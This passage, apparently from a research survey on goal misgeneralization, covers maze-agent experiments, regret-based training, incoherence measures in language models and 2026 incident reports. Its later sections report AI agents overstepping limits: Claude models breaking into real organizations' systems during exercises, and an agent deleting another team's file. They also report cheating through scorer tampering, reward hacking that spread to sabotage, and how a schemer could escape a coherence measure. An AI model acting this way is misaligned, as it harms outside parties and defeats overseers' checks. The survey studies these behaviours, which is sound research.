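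A similar result appears in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about getting AI systems to report what they know. Training that never separates two goals, as when α is 0, may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong one in new situations, but again the result gives no probability.

### Three games with a varying share of correcting levels

To see what agents learn, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games based on the ones from 2022. The agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

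| Game | Earns reward | Proxy | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
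| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They trained agents with PPO on random levels, mixing in distinguishing levels at shares from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and some on only these levels. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

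The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which agents stopped pursuing the proxy. Below that share, they generally went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. With the cheese, a share of 1 percent was too low, even though it would have given an agent about 16,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner. Each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps each, so an agent apparently saw about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps.

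In CoinRun, about 2,000 such levels had been enough to make a large difference, but that threshold is hard to compare with the one for the maze games. The CoinRun agents could play those levels repeatedly and spend up to 1,000 steps on each attempt, whereas each maze level seems to get the same 128 steps however the agent plays. The CoinRun agents also saw pictures, while the maze agents received a simpler grid of yes-or-no values.

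Even within one game, the 1 percent figure depends on how prominent the designers made the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers used six layers of the agent's input to mark the dish's position and only one to mark the cheese's, which made the proxy easier to learn. With a single layer for the dish, standard training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra layers made agents much more likely to pursue the dish.

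How rare distinguishing levels must be before agents learn the proxy also depends on how long training lasts. When these levels made up 0.1 percent of training in the same game, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce the slack. But when the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement.

### Checking that the agents were still competent

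A low score on distinguishing levels could also mean that the agents had broken down, so the researchers made two checks. On the usual levels, agents in both cheese games earned high returns whatever their training mixture, so they had learned to navigate mazes. The researchers then scored the agents on the distinguishing levels as if the proxy were the goal, giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. Agents that scored badly on the true reward scored well on this one.

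Keys and Chests has no such simple proxy score, so the researchers measured how many keys the mouse was carrying on average. Since a distinguishing level has only three chests, an agent carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many. A high average is weaker evidence of competence than a high proxy score, because an agent that gathered ten keys and then got stuck would also have a high average.

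These checks make a general breakdown very unlikely in the two cheese games, but their results are averages over many levels. The researchers didn't report how many episodes ended at the proxy and how many at neither target, so the share of failures that were proxy pursuit is unknown.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose addressing the rarity of correcting levels by training more on levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse but not in the corner. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best return is about 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. In a level with the cheese in the corner, the same agent has a regret of 0.

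In minimax regret training, an adversary program chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere, even if no one has specified what the proxy is.

The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. In deployment, such a policy earns an average return within ε of the best possible, however common distinguishing levels are there. This is because a perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

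Standard training allows an agent to earn no reward in rare levels if its average is good, but minimax regret sets the same limit on its regret for every mixture of levels. This guarantee also covers capability failures, since an agent that got stuck would have high regret too.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The adversary must be able to choose any level that might appear in deployment.
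- The reward must be correct in those levels.
- The agent must be able to see the whole level. Otherwise no single policy may be best everywhere, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

The CoinRun agent, for instance, sees only the part of the level around it.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return fails because the adversary can choose impossible levels. When the researchers tried it in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the adversary's levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of the usual levels. The agents didn't learn to play even the usual levels well. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

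### How well regret-based training worked

The researchers tested two existing methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) tries out randomly generated levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these changes could produce more versions of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

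In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with either method went to the cheese when only 1 percent of the random levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share that standard training needed. Some did so at even lower shares. The adversary usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the random mixture.

The best results came from ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by working out the best route through each level. These agents were robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels to copy, the main version of ACCEL failed. A version that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, prevented the failure even then. But its designers had to make those features editable, and in a more realistic environment they might not think of the feature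 that matters.

When the researchers kept a maze the same and moved only the cheese, some agents still failed at certain cheese positions. Regret-based training also took about twice as long on the same hardware, because the adversary needs extra play to evaluate levels. But in Cheese on a Dish, when correcting levels were rare, 200 million steps of most regret-based methods worked better than 1.5 billion steps of standard training.

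### When the regret estimate is wrong

In most environments nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tested an estimate that replaces it with the highest return any agent has earned in that level so far. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training on random levels.

In a hypothetical level with ten keys and three chests, an agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest before time runs out. If it has never done better there, the highest return on record is also about 1, so the estimated regret is close to 0 even though the true regret is nearly 2. The adversary therefore discards the level, although the agent needs to practice it. Because chests are scarce in these levels, the agent rarely does well by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL did worse than PLR because it had more freedom to change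 levels, which let the bad estimates mislead it more.

Regret is still hard to estimate, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) acknowledges. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate that scores a level highly if the critic predicted much more reward at some point than the agent went on to earn. They tested it in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way and the agent must fetch a key first. PLR did extremely poorly in these mazes with the older estimates, but with the new one it outperformed the other existing methods. A further method, which builds each level while the agent explores it, did better still but took about four times as long to train.

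Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralization, and their estimate could either help or hinder efforts to correct it. A critic trained with cheese in the corner would probably predict a reward as the mouse approaches an empty corner, and the missing reward would give the level a high score. But the method also sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, in case the level is impossible. A mouse that always goes to the corner would never solve some of the levels that could correct it, so those levels would score zero.

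### Remedies that use no new rewards

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Other researchers have tried to settle the goal with less information.

One approach is to work out which goals fit the training rewards, then choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with the ACE algorithm, which used unrewarded images from the shifted levels. When a person chose between the algorithm's two candidate rewards, the agent collected the coin in 72 percent of test levels, compared with 59 percent for the standard agent. A cautious version, which pursued the average of the two rewards without human input, reached 65 percent. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

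*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also uses unlabelled examples from the new situation, but for a reward model that scores text. The task was to pick the odd one out from five foods. In training, four of the foods were always fruit, so "choose whatever isn't fruit" worked perfectly. A reward model trained only on these examples often did no better than chance with other kinds of food. One that was also trained on unlabelled examples of the other kinds learned the intended rule.

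Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 to supervise an agent. They trained the agent in mazes where the cheese was inside a top-right region, paused after two thirds of the training and showed GPT-4 some of the agent's paths. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 choose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on those choices. The agent finished its training in the original mazes, using rewards from this model.

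The agents did better on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes, but did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner. The theory would predict this, because a reward model can correct an agent only in situations where the right and wrong behaviour differ.

The same ambiguity arises when a robot learns a reward function from people's demonstrations or corrections. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses a person's instruction to work out which parts of the scene matter, and training then discourages the reward function from depending on the rest. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has people change the scene instead. In one test, a robot arm had to learn that a laptop mattered. When people corrected only the arm's movements, every model learned to respond to the place where the laptop and a cup had first stood. When people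 moved the laptop away, one of the models learned roughly the right rule.

If no distinguishing situation is available before deployment, an agent can still ask for help when it meets one. Trinh and colleagues found that asking for help always improved a CoinRun agent's score, but asking at random moments worked much better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next move, probably because random requests often came before it had passed the coin. Asking when the agent's internal activity showed unusual patterns worked about as well as asking at random. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues have since built a benchmark for comparing ways to decide when to hand over control (*Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, 2025). The agent has no contact with the expert during training and faces changes in its environment when tested.

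## 2026: whether agents' choices between unfamiliar objects are consistent

Most experiments after CoinRun set one intended goal against one proxy that the researchers had chosen in advance. In May 2026, Brown and Young published a broader test. They showed trained agents hundreds of pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen, and checked whether the choices followed any pattern.

Their agents trained in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, about a fifth of which were walls. The goal was a black, red or blue object in the shape of a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on one and then on another with the same network. Some of the training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. The researchers trained 298 agents using PPO and a small convolutional network.

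Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 kinds of object and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Many of these pairs have no right answer. If an agent trained on red crosses has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, its training reward does not determine which is better. The experiment therefore shows which features an agent learned to pursue, but not how often it pursues the wrong goal.

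### One score for each object

Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent reaches A first, given that it reaches one of them, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance, and a lead of 400 points means 91 percent.

Such scores can fit only choices that form a ranking. Suppose an agent favours blue crosses over red rings by 100 points and red rings over green circles by another 100. The scores then predict that it will choose a blue cross over a green circle 76 percent of the time. If it favoured the circle instead, its preferences would form a loop and no set of scores could fit them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed one such loop among their 512 maze agents, but attributed it to chance because the preferences were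 so close to even.

For each agent, Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had left out every pair once. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73 percent of the left-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the agent's shares for the two objects were closer than 55 to 45. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the choices were largely consistent.

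The agents' preferences were often moderate. Brown and Young report that a prediction of an even split was off by 21 percentage points on average, so when an agent reached an object, it was the favoured one about 71 percent of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the agent must have run into the less favoured object by accident on its way to the other.

Coherence here means that an agent's choices fit a single ranking. Some studies of language models also use the word for making the same error repeatedly, which is a different property. Choices can fit a ranking without any planning. An agent that tended strongly to move towards crosses, and less strongly towards anything red, would rank the objects consistently without working out a route to any of them. The scores are also averaged over random positions, so they can't show whether an agent would make a detour for an object it favours.

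The shift was also fairly mild, since the walls, controls and visual style stayed the same and only the objects were new. The result is weak evidence of what these agents would do if their view were upside down, a change that left DeepMind's sphere-following agent stuck.

### How often agents reached neither object

An agent can rank objects consistently and still fail to reach any of them most of the time, so the relevant measure of capability failure is how often it reached neither object.

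Brown and Young treated "neither" as a third object in the Elo system and set its score to zero. An object has a negative score if the agent reached it less often than it reached nothing, not counting episodes in which the agent reached the other object first. The average score was negative, and they write that agents typically did not pursue most objects.

Brown and Young fitted a predictive model to these results, and its published settings allow a rough estimate of the rate. The end of this section explains the model. The table gives its predictions for an agent trained only on red crosses, which are calculated from those settings and are not measured frequencies.

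| Pair of objects | First object reached | Second object reached | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross and blue ring | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Blue cross and red ring | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Blue diamond and black ring | 13% | 10% | 77% |

These predictions could be quite inaccurate for a particular agent, because on average about a fifth of an agent's episodes would have to end differently to match them. But the pattern fits the negative scores. The agent usually reaches an object if one resembles its training goal, and otherwise usually reaches neither.

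It is less clear whether reaching neither object is a capability failure. An agent that has learned to pursue crosses has no target in a maze without them, and it might be as skilled as before. But in such a small maze, an agent wandering at random for 200 steps would probably reach one of the two objects fairly often. An agent that misses both in three quarters of its episodes is probably stuck or repeating a few moves, which looks like degradation. Recordings of its paths could show whether this is what happens.

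Agents trained on a greater number of colours and shapes pursued more of the objects. This fits the idea that varied training makes behaviour carry over to new situations, although here the goals varied rather than the levels.

### Why shape usually outweighed colour

An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Brown and Young call a feature salient if training on it has a large effect on what the agent later pursues. In their fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Black was probably weak because the walls were also black, so it did little to distinguish the goal.

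In the line and gem maze of 2022, by contrast, agents usually chose by colour rather than shape. The objects used in each study may explain part of the difference. If Brown and Young had trained agents only on red diamonds, they too would have concluded that agents favour colour over shape.

Another possible reason is how clearly the agents could see the objects. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the larger mazes of the older experiment, the line and the gem often took up only one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, where both shapes were visible. The two groups also used different networks, and Langosco and colleagues had already suggested that a different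 inductive bias might change the result.

Research on image recognition doesn't point to a general rule. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which Brown and Young cite in support of their finding, tested a network trained on a large collection of photographs. Given one picture that matched a new object in shape and another that matched it in colour, the network chose the shape match 68 percent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 percent on another. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues reversed the brightness of pictures, which keeps the shapes but changes the colours. Networks that did equally well on the original pictures could differ greatly on the reversed ones, so the researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape.

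Colour can also be the easier cue. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can recognize a colour from a single pixel, while recognizing a shape is much harder. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks were trained on pictures in which several features, including colour and shape, predicted the right answer equally well. Two of the three kinds of network tested relied on colour so completely that they did no better than chance when they had to use another feature.

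The claim that agents learn the simplest proxy doesn't predict much unless someone first measures which proxy is simplest for the network and pictures in question.

### Early goals persist and block later ones

Agents trained on a second goal kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to pursue crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The first group valued the feature much more, even though the feature was absent from the second stage of training.

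When the two goals shared a feature, the first also changed what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses far less than one trained only on red crosses. Its preference for red became stronger instead. The order of the two goals mattered in such cases but made little difference when they shared no features.

The rewards during training suggest why. An agent's reward usually dropped when its goal changed, then quickly recovered. In some sequences the reward didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. An agent that reaches red crosses because they are red already earns the reward, so training does little to teach it about crosses.

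Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which rats first learned that a noise predicted an electric shock. When a light then came on together with the noise before each shock, the rats learned little about the light. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a rule in which animals learn from errors in prediction. As *PALMS* (2026) explains, the noise already predicts the shock, so there is almost no error left to learn from. *PALMS* presents a program for simulating such rules, and in its simulations blocking appeared weaker when the second signal was more salient.

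### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with 10 weights, as many as there are colours and shapes. In the simplest version, each weight belongs to one feature, and an object's value, v, is the weight of its colour plus the weight of its shape. With only one object in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is

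e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model simulates training by raising the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. Training stops there because the model aims for a mixture of reward and randomness in the agent's choices, and past the target the lost randomness outweighs the extra reward. If all features are equally salient, each of the goal's two features gains

(target − current value of the goal) / 2

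Suppose the target is 2 and an agent starts with weights of 0 for red, cross and black. It trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| Stage | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After then training on a black cross | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| For comparison: trained only on a black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first stage, the red cross starts with a value of 0, so the gap of 2 adds 1 to red and 1 to cross. The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because the agent already values crosses. The remaining gap of 1 adds 0.5 to cross and 0.5 to black.

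This small example reproduces all the main effects. Red keeps its weight of 1 because no red object appears in the second stage to lower it. Cross, the shared feature, rises to 1.5. Black reaches only 0.5, half of what it would reach without the first stage, because the weight already on cross has blocked it. In the opposite order, black would end at 1 and red at 0.5. If the second goal were a black ring, which shares nothing with a red cross, all four features would end at 1 in either order.

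The weights also give predictions for new objects. For this agent, a blue cross is worth 1.5 and a red ring is worth 1. From these values, the model predicts that in episodes with both objects, the agent will reach the cross first 55 percent of the time, the ring first 33 percent of the time and neither 12 percent of the time.

If one feature is more salient than the other, it takes a larger share of the gap. For a red cross, the fitted strengths are 8.9 for the cross and 4.5 for red, so the cross would take about two thirds of the gap. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, perhaps because the two look alike at such a low resolution.

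### How well the model predicts

The full model has 57 settings, all shared by the 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted them using three quarters of the training sequences and then predicted the choices of agents trained on the rest. The table compares the full model with simpler versions. The error is 0 when the predicted chances of all three outcomes match the observed frequencies exactly.

| Version of the model | Average error on new training sequences |
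|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 |
| Ignores the order of the two stages | 0.155 |
| Training on one feature never affects another | 0.179 |
| Ignores the first stage | 0.207 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 |

Ignoring the first training stage increases the model's error considerably, so an agent's preferences depend on more than its latest goal. Ignoring the order of the stages makes almost no difference, and the researchers acknowledge that order explains little of the variation. Order mattered somewhat more in a harder test, where they fitted the model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The full model's error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 without order.

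The model correctly predicted the favoured object in 79 percent of pairs, counting only episodes in which the agent reached an object and again leaving out near-ties. The figure for Elo scores was 90 percent, but those were calculated from about 200 other choices by each agent, while the model's predictions were based only on how the agent had trained.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining error is due to chance, because Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents trained in the same way, apart from the random seed, could prefer different objects. Brown and Young argue that their many similar sequences largely substitute for repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages, such as the overall strength of crosses, but a surprising preference in a single agent could come from either its training sequence or its seed. Training several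 agents with different seeds on the same sequence would separate the two.

The study also used one network design, one training method and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model assumes that values can be added together, which suits objects made of a colour and a shape but may fail for goals such as opening chests, where the value of a key depends on how many chests are left. Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken the effects of salience and early goals, but they did not test this.

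They hope to apply the method to language models, which also go through several stages of training. In *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda based on these experiments, they say their main uncertainty is whether the method will work on those models. They also warn that different motives can produce the same behaviour, so predicting an agent's choices well may not reveal why it makes them.

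## 2025 and 2026: consistent and inconsistent errors in language models

The game agents started with random parameters and learned from one reward, or from two in turn. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then train it further in several stages, using example answers, people's ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result.

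In CoinRun the goal never changed, and the network could learn it only from reward. A language model receives a new goal in words with each request, so its training has to instil something like "do what the request asks, within limits". This makes failures harder to classify. Nobody can list everything that stayed constant across the training text and the training stages, so it is hard to say which situations would distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. A model may also do the wrong thing because it misread the request. However, these models usually write out some reasoning before they act, which gives researchers imperfect evidence of their goals.

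### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this variation to ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The title comes from a blog post in which team member Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called humans a hot mess of inconsistent behaviour and questioned whether a superintelligent AI would be any more coherent.

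The researchers put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers add up each over all the questions and define the model's incoherence as variance's share of the total error. Incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes.

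The table shows an invented question with four options, where A is correct. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer.

| Ten answers to one question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
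| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With four As and six Bs, the average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so bias² is 0.6² + 0.6², or 0.72. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average error is 1.2 and the variance is the remaining 0.48. Hägele and colleagues based their main results on a related formula that compares probabilities, but they found the same patterns with squared errors.

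The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. They recorded which automatic tests each software repair passed.

### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

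Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers sorted the questions by average reasoning length, incoherence rose with length in every model they tested. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer from which to measure bias, but the answers to these also varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

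Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* (2026) objects that their main comparison is not enough to establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues also made a better comparison, splitting the answers to each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

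Difficulty can't explain that result, but longer reasoning may still be a symptom of incoherence and not its cause, since a model that makes a mistake in one attempt may keep reasoning for longer. In the closest thing to a test of cause, a larger reasoning budget made the models more accurate and slightly less incoherent, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also helped. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can seldom do this, because it can't undo its earlier attempts.

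Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the general knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether a network becomes good at pursuing a target before or after it learns the right target. They trained networks of different sizes to copy a simple program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

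f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A sets how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The network read the position as a string of digits and had to write the program's next step. In training, it always continued from positions the program had reached, but in the test it followed its own steps, so an early mistake changed where every later step began.

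Incoherence rose with the number of steps, and as networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. They present this as a model of the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had described. However, training and testing used the same single objective, so the experiment resembles testing a CoinRun agent with the coin still at the wall. It could reveal incompetent pursuit of the right goal, but not competent pursuit of a proxy.

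### Does variation between runs show that a model has no goal?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent, and that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. The Amidar agents that stood still after a small change to their game are a similar case, because they failed very consistently but had lost their skill.

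RobertM also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true only if the schemer does so in most of its runs. Suppose an agent does a job properly in nine runs out of ten and skilfully sabotages the other, always in the same way. In the squared-error version of the measure, its incoherence is 0.9, the same as for the model that answers A nine times and B once. An agent that cheated every time but by different methods could also have high variance, if the researchers recorded its methods instead of its aim.

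So the score doesn't show whether a model has a goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part due to a wrong training objective and a part due to the model's departure from that objective. The second part includes both goal misgeneralization and errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, such as its knowledge of chemistry. The tasks could not separate these two causes, because a science question offers no obvious proxy goal for a model to pursue.

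In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. (Brown and Young's mazes concern another property, whether choices fit a single ranking.) The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment. The team revised its blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein still defends the main finding, that errors become less consistent on longer tasks and that greater intelligence does not reliably reverse this.

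### Skilled agents that ignored signs of a real target

In some failures in 2026, the models acted competently. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine in an invented scenario. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. They also weren't told which systems they could touch.

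In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database. The model had spent most of the session trying to get an account for the upload, switching methods when one failed, which looks like the pursuit of a goal rather than a reflex.

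The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the same model, one piece at a time, and they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly wrote that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The failure can be described in at least two ways. The model may have had the right goal but a false belief about where it was. Or it may have learned to get the hidden text by any route that works, a proxy for getting it without harming anyone outside the exercise. In a properly sealed exercise, both goals lead to the same behaviour, much as going right and getting the coin did in CoinRun's training levels.

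Anthropic's replays help separate these descriptions. The researchers restarted the model just before it settled on its plan and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added evidence. A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. But when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never carried out the upload by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. An agent pursuing the text by any route would have ignored that statement too.

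The timing of a reminder also mattered. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when it had just read a reminder of the exercise's limits, but in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since. This looks more like a tendency to continue whatever is already under way, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect, than like a fixed goal or a loss of skill.

The models in the other incidents responded differently to what they found. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Hints that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized its surroundings were real, but continued the attack in most replays.

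Whether this was goal misgeneralization also depends on whether the reward in training was correct. Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as those runs continued, which suggests that the reward did not directly encourage it. But Anthropic also says it is working to find and remove training tasks that reward misaligned behaviour. If such tasks had rewarded the model for going out of bounds, the cause would be an incorrect reward rather than goal misgeneralization.

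The Mythos 5 incident is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed case of goal misgeneralization. Anthropic describes the incidents as biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

### Cheating, and rewards that were wrong

Cheating is easier to count. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

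| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The individual figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, also scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, and it is wide even among models from one company. Evidently, not every capable model cheats at these rates.

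The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a narrower range in security exercises in July 2026. The five models it tested tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. These figures are lower bounds because the institute's automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

These figures don't measure the share of failures in which an agent competently pursued the wrong goal. A run without cheating may have ended in success, an honest failure or confused behavior. A count of cheating also doesn't show why the model cheated, and often the most likely reason is that cheating had earned reward before.

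In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks whose scoring it could exploit. The model learned to exploit the scoring, then also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, which the tasks had not asked for. The spread from cheating to sabotage is a surprising generalization, but the reward had favoured cheating from the start, unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats faulty rewards and faulty generalization from correct rewards as separate problems.

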